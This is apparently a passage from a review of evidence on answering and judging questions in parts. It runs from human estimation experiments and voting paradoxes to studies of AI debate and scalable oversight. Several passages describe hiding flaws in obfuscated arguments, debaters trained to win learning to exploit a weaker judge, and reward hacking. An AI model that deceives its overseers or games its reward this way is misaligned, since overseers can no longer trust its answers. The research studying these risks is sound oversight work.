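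Experiments could show how common obfuscated arguments are, but Irving said in 2025 that those done since the original trials had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem. Many experiments test only whether debate does better than some alternative by a statistically significant margin, which requires many debates and leaves little time for each. Barnes would prefer to have well-trained judges study each debate closely, and to test whether they reach the right answer almost every time.

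## Experiments with people who answer in parts

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people estimate more accurately when a question is split into parts. They usually ask one group the whole question, ask another group subquestions, and combine the second group's answers by arithmetic. Participants don't look anything up, so every fact in the estimate comes from their own memory. But the researchers usually write the subquestions, so most of these experiments can't show whether participants could have come up with them themselves.

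### Packs of film and pounds of tobacco

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, put up to five questions to 151 business students in three groups. Half of each group answered the questions whole and half answered them in parts. For each estimate the researchers divided the larger of the guess and the true answer by the smaller. If the truth is 100, guesses of 50 and 200 both have an error ratio of 2. These are the median ratios for each group:

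| Question (US unless stated) | True answer | Answered whole | Answered in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families in 1970 | 57 million | 1.3, 1.4 | 1.3, 1.2 |
| High-school dropouts in 1969 | 2.69 million | 5.3, 5.4, 5.9 | 2.2, 2.3, 6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid colour film used in 1970 | 51 million | 21.1, 10.2, 5.1 | 2.1, 7.0, 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced in 1969 | 1.8 billion | 103.2, 18.0, 9.0 | 2.1, 7.4, 5.7 |
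| Postcards sent to a Philadelphia radio contest | 66.5 million | 831.3, 351.0 | 147.8, 184.7 |

Answering in parts was significantly more accurate in nine of the 13 comparisons and less accurate in one. On the tobacco question, 64 percent of the estimates made as a whole were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20 percent of those made in parts. The gains were generally largest where people knew least, but they varied a lot. For film, the error fell tenfold in one group and by less than a third in another. On the postcard question, the typical estimate was off by a factor of more than 100 even when made in parts.

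*Structuring knowledge retrieval* (MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1988) varied how much help people got with 16 questions, such as how many people US hospitals employ. One group received subquestions and a rule for combining the answers, and another received only the subquestions. A third group had to list relevant factors and estimate each one, a fourth only had to list them, and a fifth got no help. In general, the more help people got, the more accurate they were and the more they agreed with one another.

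### When splitting makes estimates worse

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, sorted the 1988 questions by the size of the true answer and by how widely people's estimates varied. On six questions with very large answers and wide disagreement, splitting the question cut the median error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0. On five with smaller answers and little disagreement, it raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3.

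They had sorted those questions after seeing the data, so they also ran a new experiment in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates. The ratios below are geometric means:

| Question (US unless stated) | True answer | Answered whole | Answered in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
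| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 |

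Splitting helped on five of the six questions with large answers and hurt on three of the four with small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large-answer questions as roughly 20-fold, but they got this figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios instead gives a typical improvement of a little over threefold. Only the gains on the questions about area, accidents and wheat were statistically significant individually.

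The researchers conclude that splitting helps when the whole is hard to estimate and the parts are easier. The question about Argentine immigrants did not meet this condition. People's estimates of the parts varied as much as their estimates of the whole, and one part was the US population, which the typical participant got wrong by a factor of about two. People had to estimate a number in the hundreds of millions to reach one in the thousands, and their errors compounded.

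Splitting also did not make estimates more precise, though it prevented enormous errors on the questions suited to it. Across all ten questions, 10.9 percent of whole estimates came within 10 percent of the truth, compared with 9.0 percent of estimates made in parts.

### Later tests and reviews

Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, found that splitting a question had no significant effect on accuracy, whether the researchers or the participants chose the parts. People who answered the whole question at once tended to guess too low, while those who answered in parts tended to guess too high. This may explain some of the disagreement between studies. If people guess far too low, as they did with car accidents, raising their estimates will help, but the same increase can make a nearly correct guess worse.

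There are few other controlled tests. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found only a handful of studies comparing split forecasts with whole ones. Some found that splitting improved accuracy, for example when forecasters estimated a trend and its seasonal swings separately. But that is quite different from multiplying the probabilities of several stages, the practice behind the multiple-stage fallacy. The post suggests four forecasters could run a first test of that practice, with 70 forecasts, in less than six hours.

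A reader of the post objects that people who have to split a question also think about it for longer, so the extra effort may explain any gain. The 1975 study by Armstrong and colleagues partly addresses this. They told everyone in their third group to use the full 15 minutes, and those who answered in parts still did better on four of the five questions.

### How an estimate can improve without new facts

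Suppose a student guesses that Americans used 5 million packs of Polaroid colour film in 1970, a tenth of the true number. She then answers the question in parts. The true numbers of families and packs below are real, and the other numbers are invented to fit them.

| Part | Her estimate | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| Families | 50 million | 57 million |
| Share that own a camera | 80% | 70% |
| Share of those that own a Polaroid | 15% | 25% |
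| Packs per Polaroid owner per year | 10 | 6.4 |
| Share of packs that are colour | 80% | 80% |
| **Product** | **48 million** | **51 million** |

Her new estimate is within 6 percent of the truth, although two of its parts are badly wrong. She underestimates how many families own Polaroids and overestimates how much film each owner uses, and the two errors nearly cancel.

When she reached the question about packs per owner, she also used what she knew about her uncle, who takes out his Polaroid at every birthday and holiday and gets through about ten packs a year. She already knew this when she guessed 5 million, but the question about the whole country hadn't made her think of him.

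Her two errors cancelled by luck. If she had put Polaroid ownership at 40 percent, both errors would have gone in the same direction and her estimate would have been 128 million, two and a half times the correct number. Using the uncle as a typical case could also mislead her if he takes more pictures than most people.

Splitting a question can similarly make judgements of probability more reliable. To judge whether a novel appeared before 1850, a reader might first ask whether its author was dead by then. Suppose she puts the chance of that at 40 percent, and the chance that the novel is early at 95 percent if the author was dead and 30 percent if not. Her answer is then 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 56 percent. In *Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities* (1996), business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, and their judgements were more accurate and consistent when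 built up this way than when made directly. The suggested explanation is that combining several judgements reduces random mistakes and makes overly extreme answers less common.

### Finding the parts oneself

People benefit less when they have to write their own subquestions. In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) taught people to do this, then had them judge whether a wrong answer to an estimation question was too high or too low. Most learned to write usable subquestions, but their accuracy rose only from 65 to 69 percent. Lichtenstein and colleagues call this gain unimpressive, and practice on the earlier items may account for some of it. False beliefs about the facts used to answer the subquestions could also seriously bias the result.

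An earlier study, *Structuring as an Aid to Performance in Base-Rate Problems* (Lichtenstein and MacGregor, 1984), gave students problems that people often get wrong because they ignore how common something is to begin with. Listing the relevant factors didn't help. Students who received a ready-made set of steps did better than the control group on the first problem but not on the second. A tutorial worked best, but only 42 percent of the students who received it came close to the right answer on the first problem and 31 percent on the second. The ready-made steps seem to have helped students with one problem without teaching them how to split the next.

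### Listing the ways something could happen

A subquestion helped the student by reminding her of her uncle. When people judge probabilities, such reminders can change their answers without giving them any new facts.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, report an experiment about causes of death in the United States. One group of people estimated, on average, a 58 percent chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. Another group judged the kinds of natural cause separately, and gave 22 percent for heart disease, 18 percent for cancer and 33 percent for any other natural cause. These estimates add up to 73 percent, although the three kinds together make up all natural causes.

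Tversky and Koehler propose that people judge how much support each description has, and then compare:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A as the question describes it. Naming A's components can raise its support by reminding people of possibilities or making them more vivid. If A has a support of 6 and B has 4, people give A a probability of 60 percent. If naming A's components raises its support to 9, they give it 69 percent.

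In this case 73 percent was nearer the truth, since most deaths have natural causes. But listing murders, road accidents and drownings instead would have pushed people's estimates the other way. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) describes a related bias towards giving every listed option an equal share. With two options, natural and unnatural, this bias pulls the judged chance of a natural death towards 50 percent. With three natural options and one unnatural, it pulls that judgment towards 75 percent.

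So whoever chooses the split can change the answer, perhaps without meaning to. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* advises splitting the same problem in several ways and reconciling the results. That should at least show how much the answer depends on the split.

### Three judges and two premises

A group can vote on the whole question or on its parts. Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder owes damages. Under the law, he owes them if and only if he had a valid contract and broke it.

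| | Valid contract? | Did he break it? | Does he owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | **No** |

Each premise has the support of most judges, but most reject the conclusion that follows from the premises, even though no judge has contradicted herself. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox. The builder pays if the court votes on the premises but not if it votes on the conclusion.

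*The Probability of Inconsistencies in Complex Collective Decisions* (Christian List, 2005) and *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz, 2006) examine which vote is more likely to be correct. In the simplest case, each judge is right about each premise with the same probability p, greater than one half, and all errors are independent.

Suppose the builder had a contract and broke it. A judge will say so only if she is right about both premises, which has probability p². If p is 60 percent, p² is 36 percent, so a large court that votes on the conclusion will almost certainly get it wrong. With 99 judges, voting on the premises gives the right verdict about 96 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for voting on the conclusion. List shows that whenever both premises are true and p is between 50 and about 71 percent, the paradox becomes practically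 certain as the group grows.

Voting on the conclusion does better when the builder owes nothing. Suppose he had a valid contract and kept to it, and each of three judges has a 60 percent chance of being right on each question. They will clear him 85 percent of the time by voting on the conclusion and 77 percent of the time by voting on the premises. A judge who wrongly thinks he broke the contract may also wrongly think it was invalid, and her two mistakes then lead her to the right verdict.

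If all four combinations of true and false premises are equally likely, three such judges reach the right conclusion 73 percent of the time when they vote on the conclusion and 71 percent when they vote on the premises. With 99 judges, voting on the premises is much better: they are right 98 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent when they vote on the conclusion.

Bovens and Rabinowicz prove that voting on the premises is always the better way to reach the right verdict for the right reasons. If only the verdict matters, voting on the conclusion is sometimes more reliable, but less often than voting on the premises. These results assume that the two premises settle the case.

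### Judging a film review one step at a time

The three judges each considered the whole case. Ought (2020) tested whether a group could judge an argument when each person saw only one step of it.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of smaller claims and short quotations, and another expert added opposing quotations. Each participant saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

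The analysis covers 49 reviews and 2,722 judgements. Participants who saw only the claim could not tell true from false. The method classified 65 percent of the claims correctly with one level of argument and 69 percent with two. Calling every claim false would have been right 51 percent of the time. The two-level method accepted only 11 claims, of which 10 were true, and rejected 14 of the 24 true claims.

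Those figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose how to combine the judgements after seeing the results. When the judgements were combined differently, the accuracy with two levels fell to 59 percent, and four in ten of the accepted claims were false. Participants often disagreed widely about the same step. The data also don't show that two levels are better than one.

Ought studied nine false claims that judges had wrongly accepted, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence. In one argument, the main claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims supporting it were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Judges accepted the step, but the reviewer was pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history. The step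 lacked evidence for one part of the claim but contained nothing false, so the opposing expert, who could only quote from the review, had no way to point out the gap.

Other arguments failed because the meaning was spread across the whole review. One reviewer called some activists "kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. The judges saw only the quotations and could reasonably think the activists were high-school students.

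Ought concluded that the method can separate some sound arguments from unsound ones but is brittle, and proposed larger trees and rebuttals in the opposing expert's own words. It compared the participants with experts who had read the reviews, but not with ordinary people who had read them, so the trial doesn't show how much splitting reduced accuracy. A reader later replied to Owain Evans's announcement of the trial, asking what had become of the work and what that implied for supervising AI this way.

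### Ten minutes each

In a relay, one person works on a problem for ten minutes, leaves notes, and hands it to someone who has never seen it. The man who proposed the game suggested the puzzle of finding the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to make exactly five cubes, counting itself. For example, the digits of 41,063,625, which is 345³, can be rearranged to make two other cubes, 384³ and 405³. He didn't expect to get far in ten minutes, but was 75 percent confident that he could solve the puzzle alone in five hours, the length of thirty turns.

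The puzzle splits well once somebody thinks of sorting the digits. Sorting turns all three cubes above into 01234566, so a program only has to sort the digits of each cube and look for a string that appears five times. A newcomer whose notes say "write a function that sorts the digits of a number" can write it in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

When programmers tried such relays, one participant found that he made the most progress when the notes gave him a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. On other problems he inherited ten pages about everything people had already tried, and a few times he spent his whole turn reading. Some players used their turns to tidy the notes for the next player. The organisers gradually developed shared strategies, and one organiser now starts by deciding what each part must return.

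Critics of factored cognition count these trials against it, but a relay is harder than Christiano's tree of copies in one respect, because a relay player has to work out from the notes why someone asked a subquestion. In the tree, the person who asked it receives the answer and remembers why she wanted it.

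## Experiments with language models that answer or judge in parts

Experiments with language models test two different claims about splitting questions, and support for one is poor evidence for the other. The first is that a model can do better by splitting its own question and answering the parts itself. The model has no new source of facts, so any gain must come from the work of splitting and answering. The second is that splitting a question can help a stronger model pass its knowledge to a weaker judge.

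### Models that split their own questions

A language model writes a word or part of a word at a time, and does a fixed amount of calculation for each. That may not be enough to solve a problem if the model has to answer at once, but it can write down intermediate steps first and continue from them. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, cite a proof that such steps expand the range of problems a model with a fixed number of layers can solve. The steps don't change the model's stored knowledge, so this supports the view that working through parts can add something even when nobody supplies new facts.

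In early work, Ofir Press and colleagues studied the *compositionality gap*, which appears when a model can answer each part of a question but not the whole. For example, a model might know that the Titanic sank in 1912 and that William Howard Taft was US president in 1912, but fail to say who was president when the Titanic sank. Their method, Self-Ask, narrows the gap by prompting the model to write and answer subquestions before it gives a final answer. If the subquestions are also looked up on the web, a gain may come from the search instead of the splitting.

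Someone still has to choose the parts. People can fix them in advance, for example by having a model design, write, review and test a program in that order. A fixed list works for familiar tasks but can't adapt to unusual ones. A model that writes its own subquestions can adapt, but Yang and colleagues note that it may skip a necessary part or add irrelevant ones.

Splitting a problem also creates new ways to go wrong. If each step depends on the one before, an early mistake spreads to later steps. In one remedy, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that check its main facts, and answers each question separately so that the draft has less influence. In another, the model solves the whole problem several times and takes the most common answer, which helps only if the correct answer is more common than any particular wrong answer. Separate lines of reasoning can also lead to inconsistent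 conclusions, because the model follows each one without considering the others.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured the effect of a simple split, in which a model first produces an answer and then judges whether it is right. Across several models, 60 to 74 percent of the answers to programming problems and logic puzzles were right, while 76 to 91 percent of the judgements were. If a model had approved every answer, its judgements would have been right only as often as its answers. The models could therefore recognise some of their own mistakes, although recognising a wrong answer doesn't provide the right one.

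### Judges who weren't allowed to read the story

The first debate experiments that found a benefit gave the judge less information than the debaters. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) describes tests with short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The judge had to answer a question about a story she had not read. Two debaters who had read it defended different answers and could show her quotations that she knew were genuine.

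The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears from a single adviser who defends the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. Michael and his colleagues hired half of New York University's debate team for the human version. Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy and had a better sense of how likely they were to be right.

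In 2024 Akbir Khan, Dan Valentine, John Hughes and others found the same advantage with AI debaters. Judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, whereas in consultancy a more persuasive adviser made them less accurate. However, their AI judge agreed with the adviser about 90 percent of the time, and a judge who does that regardless of the truth will be right only half the time. A later study with a better-calibrated judge still found that stronger debaters improved accuracy.

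The main difficulty with the debate experiments that used hidden stories is that the judge lacked information. She could have answered many of the questions herself if she had been allowed to read the story, and a debater who showed her the right quotation gave her the information she needed. A person who supervises a powerful AI system may have the whole program or proof in front of her and still not understand it. Success with hidden stories therefore doesn't show that debate can make up for a judge's lack of ability.

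Debate helps less when judges can read the passage. Researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Zachary Kenton, also tested debate with weaker AI judges on tasks such as mathematics and science questions, without hiding a text from them, and found little or no benefit. The hidden-story results may still apply when a document is too long for the judge to read, but in that case the debaters would be saving the judge time.

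Consultancy is a weak baseline when the adviser must defend a wrong answer half the time, because people normally consult a model that gives its best answer. In *open consultancy* the adviser chooses which answer to defend, so a judge who always agrees is right as often as the adviser.

### When the judge can see the whole problem

Elasky and colleagues avoided both difficulties. A stronger model solved a problem and argued for its solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, read the solution and decided whether to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct, based on the problem, the solution and the arguments. They compared this with open consultancy, which used the same solution but no critic.

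The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver must work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying incorrect ones. If 74 percent of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 74 percent but a macro-F1 of about 43 out of 100.

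| Stronger model and judge | Task | Stronger model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in judge's score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | **+14.0** |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | **+14.0** |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | **+15.7** |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
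| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The three gains in bold are statistically significant. In those pairings, debate made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to approve a wrong solution, and not much more likely to reject a right one. Approving fewer wrong solutions matters for training because a model rewarded for wrong solutions learns to produce more of them.

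In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once there was a critic. When gpt-oss-20B, as judge, reached a correct verdict, it had worked through the problem itself 82 percent of the time in consultancy but only 31 percent in debate, where it often just summarised what the others had said. Because the weak critics and the drop in checking occurred in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show which prevented a gain.

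The largest gain from debate on programming also depended on the judge's instructions. Four passages told the judge to be sceptical and to check the solution, for instance by working through an example by hand. When Elasky and colleagues removed these passages, Qwen3.5-35B's score in consultancy rose from 69.2 to 77.4, and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points. In a sample of debates where the judge had wrongly rejected a solution that both debaters accepted, the judge tended to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes. Telling a judge to work through the parts of a problem can therefore make its judgments worse if it gets those parts wrong.

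They then replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, which was already playing both debaters. It scored 80.5 in consultancy and 3.3 points higher in debate. No model in this version had knowledge that the judge lacked, so the decomposition was closed. The small gain suggests that a separate check by a copy of the same model can help, although the gain was only about 2 points with the simpler instructions.

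Longer debates made no difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first verdict did as well as those who also read the rebuttals, and their verdicts agreed 94 to 99 percent of the time. When a second adviser defended a solution of its own instead of criticizing the first, it didn't significantly help one of the two judges given such an adviser, and it made the other less accurate.

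So knowledge passed from stronger models to weaker judges, even when nothing was hidden. But debate in this experiment was a single criticism, with no repeated splitting of a claim into smaller ones. The judges also scored within about 3 points of the critic, so a developer with an honest critic could get nearly the same result by using its verdict directly. A judge is meant to catch dishonest critics, and the experiment didn't test this because it included none.

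### Judges who already have an opinion

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges for an answer both before and after a debate, because a judge who answers correctly afterward may already have had the correct answer.

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. For each pair, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another for the false one, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The study had 507 human participants, divided among five conditions, and also used AI judges.

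Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a statistically significant increase. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The improvement with debate is less impressive than it looks, because those people began below chance and could have reached about 50 percent by tossing a coin. With only about 100 people in each condition, the nine-point difference between the final scores could also easily be due to chance.

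A separate group read a debate on one statement and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, which wasn't significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that what people learn from a debate carries over to related questions, but the evidence is weak.

Most of the AI judges were usually right before the debate. GPT-5.2 was right 84.85 percent of the time before it and 90.40 percent afterwards, a significant gain. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26 to 78.95 percent, which could be chance (p = .068). Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. A judge that starts at 85 or 90 percent has little room to improve, and its overall score hardly shows whether a debate can correct someone who is wrong.

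The researchers therefore told the judges what to believe. One topic was supersonic aircraft. Half the judges had instructions to believe that such aircraft had existed, and half that they never had. Someone who believes they never existed will probably also think that US policy in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. This put about half the judges on the right side and half on the wrong side before each debate. The changes in bold are statistically significant:

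| Judge | Own beliefs: before | After | Assigned beliefs: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | **90.40%** | 51.51% | 52.52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 52.52% | 53.79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 50.25% | **60.10%** |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 53.79% | **60.86%** |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 52.27% | 50.75% |

GPT-5.2's gain shrinks to one point, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o now improve. Opposite changes are also lost in the averages. When GPT-5.2 had a false belief, its accuracy fell from 16.67 to 5.56 percent after the debate. When it had a true belief, its accuracy rose from about 86 to 99 percent, judging from the overall figures. The debate pushed it further towards whatever it had been told to believe. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief instead rose from 3.54 to 20.20 percent, though it was still wrong four times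 out of five.

The instructions assigned beliefs to the judges by telling them to answer from a certain perspective, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may have been obeying the first instruction, even though its training data probably contained the right answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show what debate would do for a model that really held the belief. Three of the five larger models improved significantly in at least one version, so the paper's title is too sweeping.

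Carro and colleagues also had AI judges discuss the debates in panels. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of mixed models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 percent. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent but didn't improve that of the panels of copies. The mixed judges also had different personas, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models alone. Still, the result is a reason to doubt plans that rely on copies of one model to correct one another.

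### People who check a model's answer in parts

Human judges have beliefs of their own, including that the AI is probably right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether subquestions could help people overcome this belief.

In one experiment, 106 people worked on 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasons, knowing that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also got a list of subquestions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

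In one case, the question was which of two Lojban sentences meant "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The subquestions included what *klaku* and *krixa* mean. Anyone who looked them up would learn that *klaku* means "cry" and *krixa* means "scream". This looks like a good split, and experts thought that for every wrong answer, at least one of the subquestions would help a non-expert toward the right one.

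The subquestions didn't help. People who had them were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for people who didn't. Someone who did no research and always accepted GPT-4's answer would have scored 75 percent. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

This is a serious problem for the claim that people can judge the parts of a question when they can't judge the whole. But fewer than half of the subquestions on a list were often useful, and people without a list could still think of their own. The experiment therefore tested whether GPT-4's list was better than what people would have done without it.

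In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people discussed questions with a model whose answers were right 75 percent of the time. Half of the people first read an argument for each of the two possible answers. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions that the model got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so the finding needs another test.

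Raters in the study by Shi and colleagues also trusted a model too much, correcting fewer of its mistakes when it split the tasks for them. Their accuracy rose by 11.5 points on items that the model got right, but they recognised 84.9 percent of unsafe plans, compared with 89.7 percent without this help.

People did have something to add, since their mistakes differed from the model's. The model alone was right on 65.3 percent of the items and people alone did nearly as well, but someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78 percent of the time. Raters who saw three possible answers in random order, with a reason for each, weren't much better at catching mistakes. When the model's top answer was wrong and another option was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 percent of the time on one dataset and 16 percent on another. These results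 don't isolate the effect of the help, but they fit the suspicion that people accept a suggested part of an answer almost as readily as a suggested whole answer.

### What happens as the ability gap widens

Supervision matters most when the AI is much more capable than its supervisor. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) studied this with four games, including a debate game and one about hidden flaws in computer code. They report that in every game the weaker overseer succeeded less often as the system it oversaw got stronger, but that for a given difference in ability, overseers succeeded most often in debate.

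This is compatible with the finding that debate helps most when the critic is much better than the judge, because that finding concerns how much supervision improves on the judge's unaided score, not how often it succeeds. As tasks get harder for the judge, her unaided score falls, so a critic can add more even while the judge's final score gets worse. When a stronger judge replaced Qwen3.5-35B, the judge did better alone, so debate added less.

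The overall difference in ability between the critic and the judge also doesn't reliably predict whether debate will help. Debate helped when Qwen3.5-122B solved 8.5 percentage points more programming problems than its judge, but it didn't help with the two gpt-oss models, which differed by 8.7 points. A developer would do better to measure whether the critic recognises mistakes better than the judge does, and whether the judge uses that advantage.

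Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap between judge and debaters is neither very small nor very large. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters to learn from them, while small models couldn't evaluate the arguments. Human judges fit this pattern less well, because they improved even though their gap was presumably the largest. People also differ from models in much more than the size of the gap.

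### Flaws that nobody tried to hide

None of these experiments could have shown whether debate still works when a debater uses obfuscated arguments. Testing this would require a debater with a reason to deceive, a problem hard enough to hide a flaw in, and an opponent who knows that the conclusion is wrong but not where the argument fails.

In the hidden-story debates, one side defended a false answer, but the opponent could look for the relevant passage and quote it. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' study also defended false statements, but these were simple factual claims, and 300 words leave little room for a long argument. Elasky and colleagues let their debaters defend whatever they thought was right. GPT-4's subquestions about Lojban weren't meant to mislead anyone.

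Training debaters to win makes deception more likely. Carro and colleagues mention two experiments from 2026 that trained debaters this way. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker judge made models more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that debate led to less *reward hacking* than a standard form of training on AI feedback. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task well. The second result is encouraging because it concerns what a model learns to do, which a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of debates doesn't measure. Neither result shows how often a trained debater could hide a flaw from an equally able opponent.

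### Experts who each know one field

The judges so far all had to assess a whole answer, even when they saw it in pieces. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) instead divides the judging among experts. A cardiologist who doesn't know what is wrong with a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease.

Suppose an AI system answers questions with K options, and each option belongs to a different expert. For each question, the researchers choose an expert at random and ask whether her option is the right one. If she says no, they check whether the system avoided that option. Let q be the share of these cases in which it did. Its accuracy A can then be estimated as:

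A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four options, a system that avoids the rejected one 90 percent of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 percent. This is because a system that is right 70 percent of the time is wrong 30 percent of the time, and in a third of those cases its wrong answer is the one the randomly chosen expert rejected. It therefore picks the rejected option 10 percent of the time.

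The experts can thus find out how often the system is right even if none of them could answer a single question alone. But this method requires many more judgements. With four options and an accuracy of 70 percent, the researchers need nearly four rejections for the same precision as one correct answer. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20 percent, they need 71.

The method also magnifies errors in q, so with 16 options, an error of one percentage point changes the estimated accuracy by 15 points. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the method estimated a model's accuracy at 10.8 percent, while an estimate from correct answers was 19.4 percent. On medical abstracts, the two estimates were much closer, at 68.8 and 70.4 percent.

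No experts took part in these tests. Yin and colleagues derived the rejections from the known answers, so every imaginary expert was right about her own field. Real fields overlap, and a cardiologist may wrongly rule out heart disease when a patient also has a lung condition.

Yin and colleagues point out that their method doesn't split the task itself. But if every expert looked at the same patient, their answers could rule out one option after another. If three experts correctly reject the three wrong options out of four, only the right diagnosis remains, and the group knows something that none of its members could have worked out alone. If the right diagnosis isn't among the four, though, and the last expert never examines the patient, the same reasoning will lead the group to a wrong diagnosis.
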